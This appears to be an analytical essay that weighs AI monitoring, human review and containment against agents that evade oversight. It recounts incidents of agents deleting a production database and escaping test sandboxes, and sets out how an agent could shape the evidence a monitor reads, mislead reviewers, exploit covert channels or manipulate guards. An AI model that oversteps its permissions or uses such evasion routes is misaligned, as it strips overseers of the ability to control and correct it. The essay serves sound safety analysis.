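# Does the risk of evasion favor containment and human review over AI monitoring?

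## The argument from evasion, and the three safeguards it compares

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools. It can search files, write and run code, log in to outside services and work through multi-step tasks with little help. The companies that build and run agents rely on three main safeguards against harm from them. An AI monitor is a second model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and flags or blocks what looks harmful. In human review, a person reads a proposed action, a plan or finished work, before or after it takes effect. Containment limits what the agent can reach, with a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), a closed network or narrow permissions. These limits hold whatever the agent intends.

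During 2026, agents at several organizations got out of test environments or acted on real systems in ways their operators had not intended. These incidents sharpened an old disagreement about where safety effort should go. Some people argue that a capable agent will be able to hide from a monitor, so developers would do better to isolate their agents and have people check the work. This sounds sensible, but it relies on the much less obvious assumption that agents can't also evade isolation and human checking.

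### One deleted database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, along with the backups. The agent was Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was the live one containing customers' reservations. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider Railway. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a practice copy of the real system, when it hit a problem with credentials and tried to fix it without being asked. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent used an access token that was intended for a limited function but gave broad powers over the company's infrastructure. The backups were on the same storage volume as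 the data, and the most recent restore point was months old.

An AI monitor placed between the agent and Railway would have read the call, and perhaps the reasoning text before it, and would have had to work out that deleting this volume was not part of a staging task. Deletions are routine in staging, so the wording of the call alone might not have shown this. The monitor would also have had to decide before the call went through, and many monitors don't work that way. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents delivers its review about 30 minutes later, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). The deletion took nine seconds, so a review that late could not have stopped it.

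A human reviewer would have seen the same call as a request for permission. People have a real advantage here, since a developer at PocketOS knows what the company must not lose. But the developer has to understand the request and still be reading requests when the dangerous one arrives. *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an August 2025 essay in Understanding AI, argues in favor of human supervision. Yet its writer admits to often not understanding what the coding agent Claude Code was trying to do or why, and to growing so annoyed by the prompts that giving blanket permission for many common commands seemed better.

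Containment doesn't require any judgment about the call. If the token had covered only staging, Railway would have refused the deletion whether the agent was confused, tricked or scheming. Containment is so attractive as an answer to evasion because it works regardless of the agent's motive. In the PocketOS case, though, somebody had intended the token to be narrow, and it wasn't.

### The argument in steps

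Written out, the argument from evasion is short:

1. An agent that tries to hide what it does can get harmful actions past an AI monitor.
2. Containment and human review are less open to evasion of this kind.
3. So developers should move effort from AI monitoring to containment and human review.

Evidence for the first step has been growing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before their release. Drawing on that testing, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that allow a monitor to catch an agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. One such property is an informative chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes as it works toward an answer or action. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites Google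 DeepMind's remark that its model Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its chain of thought remains legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation. The same paper mentions press reports that the design of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed these reports.

This is evidence about how easy evasion would be, but not about how often agents attempt it. A monitor also loses access to a model's reasoning when the model stops writing it out simply because it no longer needs to. Still, the argument's first step seems safe, since hardly anyone who runs monitors believes they catch everything.

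The argument depends on its second step, because if containment and human review are as open to evasion as monitoring is, the failures of monitors give no reason to prefer them, however many researchers find. An experiment in which an agent evades a monitor provides only half of the comparison. The same agent, trying equally hard, would also have to be tested against a sandbox and a reviewer.

There are decent reasons to expect the second step to hold. A sandbox doesn't have to interpret the agent's behavior, so the agent can't get past it by appearing harmless. A human reviewer knows the business and doesn't share a training history with the agent, whereas another language model might. But there are also reasons for doubt, some of them from people who recommend these safeguards. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary practices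 from three US government agencies, advises developers to limit each agent's access to what its task requires and to restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible. It also advises them to design these controls expecting that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities."

Human review is also vulnerable, because a coding agent typically submits its work with a written account of what it did and why. In an analysis summarized by Help Net Security, researchers at the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI found that reviewers tend to go along with the intent stated in that account, which makes the review less independent than it looks. This is a minor problem when the agent is honest and has ordinary blind spots, but an agent trying to evade review could use its account to mislead the reviewer.

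Even if the second step is sound, the third does not follow from it alone. A safeguard can be harder to evade and still be a poor use of effort if it is slow or expensive, if it blocks a lot of useful work, or if people have time to examine only a small fraction of what agents do. The third step also treats the safeguards as competing for one budget, but in practice they often run in series. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), a monitor that detects something concerning can trigger automated safeguards or human review. Using a monitor to choose which actions people will look at is called triage, and a developer who cut back on monitoring in favor of human review would take away the reviewers' means of finding what to read.

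### Miss rates and false alarms

Comparing safeguards takes two numbers. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that a safeguard lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags or blocks. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent takes 10,000 actions, that 10 of them are harmful, and that a monitor flags 108 in all:

| | Flagged or blocked | Let through | Rate |
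|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful actions | 8 | 2 | Miss rate: 2 in 10, or 20% |
| 9,990 harmless actions | 100 | 9,890 | False-alarm rate: 100 in 9,990, or about 1% |

Because harmful actions are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 1% produces mostly false alarms. Only 8 of the 108 flags are real, so any reviewer would find about 12 false alarms for every real one and start to skim.

A typical monitor gives each action a suspicion score, and its operator sets the score at which an action is flagged. Lowering that threshold catches more harmful actions but also interrupts more harmless ones. A miss rate therefore means very little without the false-alarm rate, because any monitor can reach a miss rate of zero by flagging everything.

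Human reviewers and sandboxes also have miss rates and false-alarm rates, although their advocates seldom describe them that way. A developer who has granted blanket permission for a type of command has a false-alarm rate of zero for that command and a miss rate of 100%. With containment, a false alarm is a legitimate action that the limits block, and a miss is a harmful action that the limits allow or that gets through a hole in them. There is constant pressure to loosen the limits, because a tightly confined agent is often useless. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI gave its agents internet access in a cybersecurity test so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real systems.

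### Mistakes, hijacking and evasion

Both rates depend on the kind of harmful action the safeguard is used against, and agents do harm for at least three different reasons.

An agent may simply make a mistake, as the one at PocketOS apparently did. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it tried to disguise the deletion. The form a mistake takes doesn't depend on the safeguard, so the share of mistakes a safeguard missed last month is a fair guide to the share it will miss next month, as long as the agent and its tasks stay much the same.

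In a hijacking, which security researchers call prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and the agent reads them while doing its job and follows them as if they came from its user. Here there is an intelligent opponent, who may well know which safeguards are in place but is outside the system and has to work through whatever text the agent reads.

Strategic evasion means that an agent chooses its behavior so that a safeguard will not notice or stop it. Because the agent is inside the system, it may know a good deal about how its operator checks its work, and it can hold back from a harmful action until it expects the action to get through. A miss rate measured on unintentional mistakes is then a best case, and how much higher the rate would be under evasion is unknown.

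NIST, NSA and CISA formally draw one of these distinctions. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise its operator's policies or security measures. They exclude actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor, because an adversary instructed them. The definition still covers both mistakes and evasion, so even a careful count of control incidents isn't enough to tell how many of the agents involved were hiding anything.

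Most studies of monitors, reviewers and sandboxes measure only mistakes and hijacking, because researchers can collect mistakes from logs and write the planted instructions used for hijacking themselves. An agent that evades on its own initiative is hard to produce on demand, and successful evasion leaves no record. Researchers usually order a model to evade instead, which tests how well it can evade but not whether it would do so without being told to.

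Evasion in this sense requires no malice. *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, an Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece on the containment failures of 2026, insists that the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were only pursuing the objectives they had been given. Anthropic's models mistook real systems for part of the exercise, whereas OpenAI's model appears to have recognized the boundary and treated it as an obstacle to finishing its task. If that reading is right, Anthropic's case was closer to a mistake, but OpenAI's model was already working to defeat a safeguard. This should worry people who expect evasion only from future agents with secret plans.

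### Who holds which view

The case for putting prevention first has official support in Britain. In August 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), responded to the recent incidents by warning that relying on detection alone after the fact "will not be enough." People quote this in support of containment, and it partly supports it. But Whitehouse was objecting to finding out too late, and in the same statement he asked for real-time oversight, which monitors can provide.

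Ziv Karliner, who heads the security company Pillar Security, makes a fuller case in a commentary for SC Media. Karliner argues that an agent should never be able to grant itself authority because an action would help it finish a task, so the limits have to be set in credentials and access controls outside the model. For example, an agent that reconciles invoices may read financial records and propose corrections, but changing a vendor's bank details should take separate authorization, even if the agent concludes that the change would resolve the discrepancy. Karliner has a product to sell, but the advice is sound security practice. It is also less one-sided than the slogan about boundaries suggests, because it includes monitoring of the agent's tool use and human approval for consequential actions. Karliner's own research team presented seven case studies of sandbox escapes involving popular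 coding tools, in which trusted software outside the sandbox acted on what the agent produced. Karliner concludes that the boundary has to include every system that trusts the agent's output, which is a lot to secure.

A second camp holds that people must decide. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes this a legal duty for high-risk systems. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarize the Act in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and intervene, override or reverse it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues agree that human oversight is critical. Testing before release is insufficient because developers cannot list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, and reading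 only the finished output misses errors made along the way, so somebody has to watch the agent while it works.

But the main claim of Mitchell and colleagues' paper is that agents, as companies now build them, wear down the people who oversee them. Users approve one request after another until they stop paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. They also lose the skills that review depends on, because the agent does the work that kept those skills fresh. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to deliberately add friction to their interfaces, and want employers to rotate reviewers and train them to recognize fatigue. Their paper gives mixed support to the second step of the argument, because they defend human review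 as it could be, while most of their evidence is about how badly it goes now.

The opposite view starts from approval fatigue and holds that automated checks outperform tired people. Its best-known proponent is Anthropic, which has tested human reviewers and AI monitors on dangerous actions. A monitor reads the ten-thousandth action as carefully as the first, and it can keep up with an agent that produces text faster than anyone can read. Anthropic's handling of its own coding agents is consistent with this view. According to Help Net Security, it runs a layered monitoring pipeline in which people review roughly thirty summaries a week. However, a monitor's consistency helps most against mistakes. If an agent has found something that the monitor overlooks, the monitor will overlook it every time.

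Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that containment depends on detection. Writing in December 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, Verma observes that laboratories moved quickly to tighten containment after the summer's incidents, but argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the agents can do. This challenges the third step, because a developer who shifts effort from monitoring to containment may lose the means of learning that the containment has failed. An advocate of boundaries could answer that a good sandbox works whether or not anyone is watching, but someone still has to find out whether a particular sandbox is good.

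The remaining position is that the safeguards should overlap, and most of the institutions that run frontier agents have adopted it. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks and oversee it, and calls for new technical practices and controls. After the incident in its own cybersecurity tests, AISI paused its riskiest evaluations. Before it would resume them, it combined containment with monitoring by tightening control of internet access and adding real-time monitoring, and it also reconsidered how it designs the tests.

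OpenAI states the principle most plainly in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which describes several layers of protection, arranged so that when one fails the others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alert. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains wider access in deployment, alignment and system-level controls become more important. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. But after its models escaped a test environment in July and reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone," so it extended its monitoring to most of the places where its frontier models run.

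## Theory: how each safeguard can fail against an agent that adapts

A monitor lets a harmful action through when it wrongly classifies the evidence as harmless. A sandbox makes no such judgment and lets the action through when someone has left a path open. The argument from evasion relies on this difference, so evaluating it requires knowing what each safeguard needs in order to work and how much of that an adapting agent can take away.

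### Evidence that the agent helps to write

An AI monitor works if four conditions hold. The harmful action has to leave a trace in the material the monitor reads. The monitor has to distinguish that trace from the traces of ordinary work. It has to do so in time for a person or a program to stop the action. And the agent must not be able to switch the monitor off, change its instructions or rewrite its logs. An agent can evade the monitor if any one of these conditions fails.

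The agent has most influence over the second. It writes the chain of thought, the code, the comments and the closing summary, so it produces much of the evidence used to judge it. An agent can write anything in a summary, but it can't do much about an operating system's record of which files changed, since it had to change the files to do the harm. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a security checkpoint for agents, draws a similar distinction between monitoring an agent's tool calls, which shows only the actions the agent declares, and placing a checkpoint at the level of the machine's inputs and outputs, which shows every event in both directions.

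A language model used as a monitor can also fail by mistaking the text it is judging for instructions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a security analysis that treats agents as a kind of operating system, describes this weakness in safety rules written into an agent's own prompt. The model receives the rule and the untrusted data in the same input, so the data can override the rule, however carefully the rule is worded. Placing the check outside the agent helps, but a model doing the checking still receives text that the agent controls.

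Evasion is still difficult. The agent has to predict what the monitor will flag, usually without seeing the monitor's scores, and a wrong guess may get the agent shut down.

A human reviewer also judges evidence that comes partly from the agent. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions for human oversight to be effective. The reviewer needs causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or the outcome (a broken stop button doesn't count). They need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognize the risk and the remedy. They need self-control, which includes being able to keep paying attention. Finally, they need fitting intentions, which means they must want to prevent the harm.

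An agent could in principle work against any of the four, but epistemic access is the most vulnerable. Sterz and colleagues require the reviewer to have enough knowledge, not perfect knowledge. For a factory robot, that amount is fairly fixed and an employer can train people to reach it, but when an agent chooses what to leave out of its report, how much the reviewer needs to know depends on the agent.

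Reviewers can also lose track when no agent is hiding anything. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that when several agents share a task, each log may be readable even though none contains the whole chain of reasoning. The report suggests asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished job and measuring how much they get right.

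A human reviewer's main advantage is being able to check what happened without relying on the agent's account. They can phone the customer, open the database or ask a colleague whether anyone requested the change. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary gives up this advantage and does a monitor's job more slowly. An AI monitor with its own access to the database could do some of the same checking, so having independent evidence matters more here than being human.

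### The confinement problem

Containment avoids these difficulties, but it has a demanding condition of its own, which computer scientists worked out half a century ago.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that somebody else wrote. The program needs the data to do its work, but the customer wants to be sure it won't also pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem and required a solution to work for any program, including one written to leak. A method that met this standard would work as well against strategic evasion as against an ordinary bug.

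Total isolation, which forbids a program to call any other program, is enough to confine it. Lampson called this rule "quite impractical," since even harmless-looking calls to the supervisor, the core of the operating system, can leak information. The relaxed version lets a confined program call other programs if they are also confined or if the customer trusts them. The supervisor can't be confined, so the customer has to trust it.

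Relying on containment means trusting its designers to have found and blocked every route by which information can leave. Lampson sorted these routes into three kinds. Some use storage that one program can write and another can read. Others are legitimate channels, such as the bill for a service, since the service's owner must get a copy. The third kind, covert channels, are things nobody meant for communication, such as a program's effect on how busy the machine is. Lampson argued that a trustworthy supervisor was possible, but the argument started from the six examples Lampson had been able to think of. Lampson conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

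Lampson proposed that the customer, not the program, should determine what goes into legitimate and covert channels. This works for a bill, because the customer can calculate what it should say from the vendor's published terms. It doesn't work for the main output of an AI agent, because a customer who already knew what the output should say wouldn't need the agent. The agent's output also has more room for hidden information. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill can carry a few bits or tens of bits of it, while a coding agent may hand over thousands of lines of code that somebody intends to run.

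Lampson also proposed a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage: limiting how much information a covert channel can carry. An operator can do this with an agent's side channels, but limiting the main output as tightly would block the work the agent is meant to deliver.

### Why a useful agent needs openings

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for secure systems. The best known is least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the privileges needed for the job. It is meant mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The PocketOS token violated this principle because it carried more privileges than its job needed.

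But a job can require many permissions. A coding agent has to read the company's code, download other people's software, run tests and submit changes, and it could do harm through any of these permitted actions. Suppose a customer service agent may issue refunds of up to $200. It can't empty the company's account in one transfer, but it can issue many bad refunds. The boundary will allow all of them because a bad refund is the same kind of action as a good one. A daily limit would reduce the loss but still wouldn't separate the good refunds from the bad.

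An agent can also use one opening to reach others. Reid and colleagues describe how an agent's reach can grow while it works, as it takes up channels and tools that nobody considered when setting the limits. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate a version of this problem with a fictional user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever get at a certain file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on. An operator who wants to know whether an agent can reach the production database has to make the same checks in every system the agent can touch.

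### The people who guard the boundary

People are among the weak points in containment. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considers an "Oracle AI" that does nothing except answer questions, which seems to be the tightest confinement in which a very capable AI could still be useful.

A confined AI's answers have to reach somebody to be useful. That person can act in the world and may also be able to change the terms of the confinement, so an AI that can influence its guards has a possible way out even if the hardware and software are flawless. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong's 2013 follow-up, warns that people remain vulnerable to traps and to social engineering, which means manipulating somebody into granting access or doing a favor. They may also become dependent on the oracle. Dependence is perhaps the most plausible of these dangers,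 because people who rely on a system every day will find reasons to loosen its restrictions even if it never deceives them.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried about superintelligence, but a weaker version of their argument applies to ordinary agents. At every approval prompt, a person decides whether the agent may proceed after seeing the agent's own action and explanation. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Secure human oversight of AI* that human oversight creates a new attack surface.

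Confinement can still reduce risk. *Thinking inside the box* concludes that this limited kind of AI might be safer than an unrestricted one, though still potentially dangerous. The 2013 paper goes further and calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs. That seems right. A gullible guard is much less of a problem if no guard can open the boundary alone. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended locks that need two keys held by different people, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single deception or breach of trust is enough to open them. The second key adds less protection if both keyholders read the same misleading account.

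### After a safeguard has failed

A comparison of safeguards should consider both how easily an agent can get past each one and what happens afterward, starting with whether anyone notices.

Mostly, nobody notices when a monitor or a human reviewer misses something harmful. A monitor that misses a harmful action raises no alert, just as it raises none for a harmless one, and a reviewer's approval looks the same on a bad change as on a good one. Reid and colleagues warn that human oversight can be overloaded long before any specific failure gets past it, so a clean record is weak evidence that people are still reading carefully.

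Containment depends heavily on how its builders write the rules. Saltzer and Schroeder compared rules that list what a program may do with rules that list what it may not. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, possibly unnoticed. This is a good reason to give agents a list of approved connections instead of banned ones. Such a list doesn't help expose flaws in the software that enforces it, because normal work doesn't include trying forbidden paths. Lampson noted that a program that does its job badly leaves the customer with incorrect results as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

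Containment has a clearer advantage in limiting the size of a loss. A monitor or reviewer can't limit the damage from an action they miss, but permissions can. If an agent misuses a credential that covers one folder, the direct loss is at most that folder. But if the agent escapes its sandbox, the damage is limited only by what the surrounding network allows.

Some harm is also easier to undo. *Kairos* separates changes to stored data, which a system can stage before committing them, from effects on outside parties, which become irreversible as soon as the agent sends a message. Delaying outgoing messages gives a slow monitor or a busy reviewer time to catch harmful ones.

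The safeguards are harder to rank by how fast they can be repaired, and for lack of data the ranking has to rely on practical reasoning. An operator who learns of a badly scoped credential can replace it in minutes, and the new one constrains every agent that uses it. A flaw in the isolation software may take much longer to fix, and an opening that the agent needs for its work has to stay. An operator can also change a monitor's instructions or threshold quickly, but the change may cover only the example that exposed the problem, and a lower threshold causes more false alarms. Human review is probably the slowest to improve, since employers have to train reviewers or hire more.

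Developers may try to fix bad behavior by training the agent until the monitor stops flagging it. This can make things worse, because the agent may learn to avoid the flags while continuing the behavior. Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping safety monitors' scores out of any training signal.

Human review becomes less effective as agents grow more capable, because agents improve much faster than reviewers do. For AI monitoring, the capability gap between the agent and the monitor matters more than the agent's capability alone. Developers can upgrade the monitor too, but the cost of having it read everything pushes them toward a smaller model.

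A more capable agent is no better at crossing a containment boundary that has no flaw, but it is more likely to find a flaw that nobody knows about. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed rating a barrier by the work it takes to defeat it. For example, a person at a keyboard would need a long time to try all 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, but a computer that tries a million a second would finish in less than half a second. They added that many protection mechanisms don't allow such a calculation, because the attacker has to wait for an accidental failure or search for an error in the implementation, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. A more capable agent shortens the search by an unknown amount. Defenders can use strong models to search for flaws first, as OpenAI does. But operators also have more reason to give wide permissions to an agent that can do more with them.

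### What each safeguard needs from the others

Containment depends on detection, as Verma argued. A monitor or a person has to notice unexpected traffic or an altered file.

Human review depends on triage. Reid and colleagues would let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and reserve human review for those that are irreversible, novel or high in impact. A program has to do that sorting, and if it classifies a harmful action as low-risk, no person will see it. Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access and roll back its work, because otherwise they could approve actions but not intervene. Revoking access is a form of containment, and it works only if the agent has no other way in.

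Monitoring depends on containment more than its advocates tend to mention. Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a reliable record of a break-in could replace elaborate prevention. Their example was an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can get in easily but has to damage the cabinet, so the next user will notice. They doubted this would work in computers, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the records of tampering. Containment therefore has to keep the agent from writing to the monitor's logs.

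Containment also determines how much of an agent's activity a monitor covers. In the design that *Kairos* describes, isolation leaves the agent only monitored channels, so the checkpoint's coverage doesn't depend on which tool the agent uses. Without isolation, a monitor on the main channel would miss any action the agent took through another one.

This counts against the third step of the argument from evasion, because shifting effort from monitoring to containment and human review also weakens those two safeguards.

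### Is containment different in kind?

An advocate of containment could accept all of this and still argue that a boundary is different, because an agent can mislead a monitor or persuade a reviewer but can't persuade a boundary.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) makes this claim precise by building on the reference monitor, an idea from the early 1970s. A reference monitor is a checkpoint that examines every attempt to reach a protected object, that nobody can tamper with, and that is small enough for people to analyze fully. Despite its name, this kind of monitor applies fixed rules, so it belongs with containment rather than AI monitoring. The paper proves that whatever actions an agent proposes, those the checkpoint allows will satisfy a written contract. The proof assumes nothing about how the language model behaves.

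*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) explains that a safety guarantee based on a model of one agent depends on how that agent behaves. A guarantee against every agent requires isolation, so that an agent can act only through the checkpoint. It's hard to see how anyone could prove a similar guarantee for an AI monitor or a human reviewer, since the proof would have to cover everything an agent might write to them.

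The best reply is that the people who build and operate boundaries make mistakes. The proofs depend on assumptions that such mistakes can break. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* assumes that every action goes through the checkpoint and that the checkpoint reads each action correctly. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) proposes a standard for releasing high-risk actions. Its "deployment assumptions" include that the checker is protected and that no path goes around it, and each operator is left to make these true.

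Even specialists make mistakes when they build enforcement gates for agents. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) presents a gate called SoundGate, and the effort to verify it formally exposed two bugs in its implementation. SoundGate comes with a tool that scans for code that skips the gate, but according to the paper, this tool makes accidental bypass harder "and no more."

Some supposed boundaries hold only while the model complies. *Ring-0 by Default* calls these boundaries "degraded", and an instruction to stay out of a folder would be one. A checkpoint can also fail by correctly enforcing the wrong rule. At PocketOS, the token had permission to delete the database, and the published accounts show no fault in the enforcement.

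This is a strong reply, but it doesn't show that containment is as easy to evade as monitoring. Most errors in a boundary exist before the agent starts work and don't change in response to what it writes. Testers can look for them in advance, and a repaired hole stays repaired until somebody changes the system. A monitor's errors depend partly on what the agent chooses to show it. So the second step of the argument from evasion is sound for harm from actions the job never requires, such as a staging agent deleting a production database. It is much weaker for harm done through permitted work, such as the bad refund or a bad line of code. In those cases, a perfect boundary can limit the loss, but a monitor or a person still has to tell good work from bad.

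The table compares the safeguards as they would stand against an agent that adapts.

| | AI monitor | Human review | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be true | Harm leaves a trace that the monitor can recognize in time | The reviewer knows enough, stays attentive, can intervene and wants to | The boundary has no flaw, and every permitted connection is safe |
| What the agent needs | Evidence that looks harmless to the monitor | An account that the reviewer believes, or a reviewer who has stopped checking | An unknown hole, a harmful use of a permission, or a guard who opens the gate |
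| Is failure noticeable? | Rarely | Rarely | Wrongly blocked work is; leaks and unknown holes usually aren't |
| Is harm bounded? | Not by the monitor | Not by the reviewer, unless the action is reversible | Yes, up to what the permissions or the next wall allow |
| Speed of repair | Fast, but may fix only the known example | Slow | Fast for a bad credential, slower for flawed software; necessary openings remain |
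| Effect of a more capable agent | Weakens it unless the monitor improves too | Weakens it | None on a sound boundary; makes existing flaws easier to find |
| What it needs from the others | Containment, to protect it and close side routes | Monitoring to direct it, containment to make "stop" effective | Monitoring or people, to notice a breach |

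## Theory: coverage, repeated attempts and shared failures

A company that runs agents has to check a great many actions, an agent can try more than once, and most operators use several safeguards together. These facts change how much protection a given miss rate provides. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful, and that its 20 reviewers can each read 200 actions a day carefully.

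### What 20 reviewers can find

Together the reviewers read 4,000 actions a day, so their coverage is 0.4%. If they pick actions at random, they read on average 0.04 of the ten harmful actions each day, or one every 25 days. The company would need 5,000 reviewers to read every action.

An AI monitor with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would flag nine of the ten harmful actions and about 4,000 harmless ones. The reviewers could just about read all the alerts. If they recognize harm when they see it, they would find nine harmful actions a day instead of 0.04, which is 225 times as many with the same staff and hours.

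It's still tedious work, since only about one alert in 445 is real. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through the very similar case of a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

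Triage beats random reading as long as the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, *c*, is larger than the share of all actions that it flags, *f*. If *H* of *N* actions are harmful, the monitor flags *fN* actions, including *cH* harmful ones. The harmful share is therefore *cH/(fN)* among alerts and *H/N* among all actions, so an alert is *c/f* times as likely to be harmful as an action picked at random. Neither the rarity of harm nor the reviewers' own miss rate affects this comparison, provided the miss rate is the same for alerts as for other actions.

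In the example, *f* is about 0.4%. The table shows the effect of evasion lowering *c* while reviewers still read only alerts.

| Share of harmful actions the monitor catches | Harmful actions found per day | Compared with random reading |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 225 times as many |
| 50% | 5 | 125 times as many |
| 10% | 1 | 25 times as many |
| 1% | 0.1 | 2.5 times as many |
| 0.4% | 0.04 | the same |
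| 0% | 0 | none |

Even if an agent hides nine in ten harmful actions from the monitor, reviewers who use it for triage still find 25 times as many as they would by reading at random. The miss rate has to reach 99.6% before they would do as well without the monitor. Evidence that agents can often evade monitors is therefore a poor reason to have people review actions without one.

The miss rate could go even higher. An agent that knew what the monitor treats as harmless might make its harmful actions less likely to trigger an alert than ordinary work. Reviewing alerts would then find fewer harmful actions than reviewing the same number of actions chosen at random. Axelsson notes more generally that a badly designed detector can do worse than a randomized test. The company might not notice, because if the monitor stopped catching anything harmful, the daily number of alerts would only fall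 from about 4,009 to about 4,000. The reviewers would stop finding real cases, but that would also happen if the agents had started behaving well.

This is the reason to keep some random reading. If reviewers move 400 of their 4,000 daily readings from alerts to randomly chosen actions, they catch 8.1 harmful actions a day instead of nine. But every action then has some chance of being read, and the company has some way to learn what its monitor misses.

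It would learn slowly, though. If all ten harmful actions escape the monitor every day, 400 random readings a day will include one about every 250 days, so finding none for several months would be weak evidence that none are escaping. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. By the same method, the company would need about 460,000 random readings with no harmful action among them to be 99% confident that no more than ten actions in a million are harmful. Those readings would take all 20 reviewers 115 days, even if they did no other reviewing.

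Reading actions at random works much better when the pool is smaller. Suppose only 10,000 of the million actions can touch production systems or customers' money, and all ten harmful actions are among them. Reviewers who read 400 of these at random each day would cover 4% of the pool and find a harmful action every two and a half days on average. Narrow permissions keep the pool small, so containment helps reviewers even when it blocks none of the harmful actions.

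### Many steps and many tries

Some harms take several steps. An agent that wants to steal a database may have to find a credential, open a connection, copy the data and send it out. If a monitor catches each harmful step independently with probability *d*, the chance that all *n* steps pass is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. Even a monitor that catches only 30% of harmful steps will let a ten-step plan through less than 3% of the time, assuming somebody acts on the first alert.

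The formula holds only if the monitor's misses are independent, so that getting one step past it doesn't make the next step easier. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. One misses at random, so a five-step plan gets past it once in 100,000 attempts. The other always catches nine kinds of harmful action and always misses the tenth, so an agent that uses only the tenth kind gets all five steps past it every time. A test on a mixed sample would give both monitors the same score.

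Repeated attempts help the agent when a single success is enough. In the running example, the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions. If the agent makes ten separate attempts a day, the chance that at least one gets through that day is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

Boundaries have the same weakness. If each attempt has a probability *q* of finding a usable flaw, the chance that *m* attempts find one is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ. For *q* = 0.001 and *m* = 1,000, this is about 63%. If agents take a million actions a day and one in a thousand happens to test the boundary, they make 1,000 attempts a day, and the chance of a breach reaches about 95% by the end of the third day.

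Copies of the agent make this worse. A thousand copies trying once each are as likely to succeed as one copy trying a thousand times, if they try different things. A flaw that one copy finds will work for every copy in the same kind of sandbox until someone fixes it.

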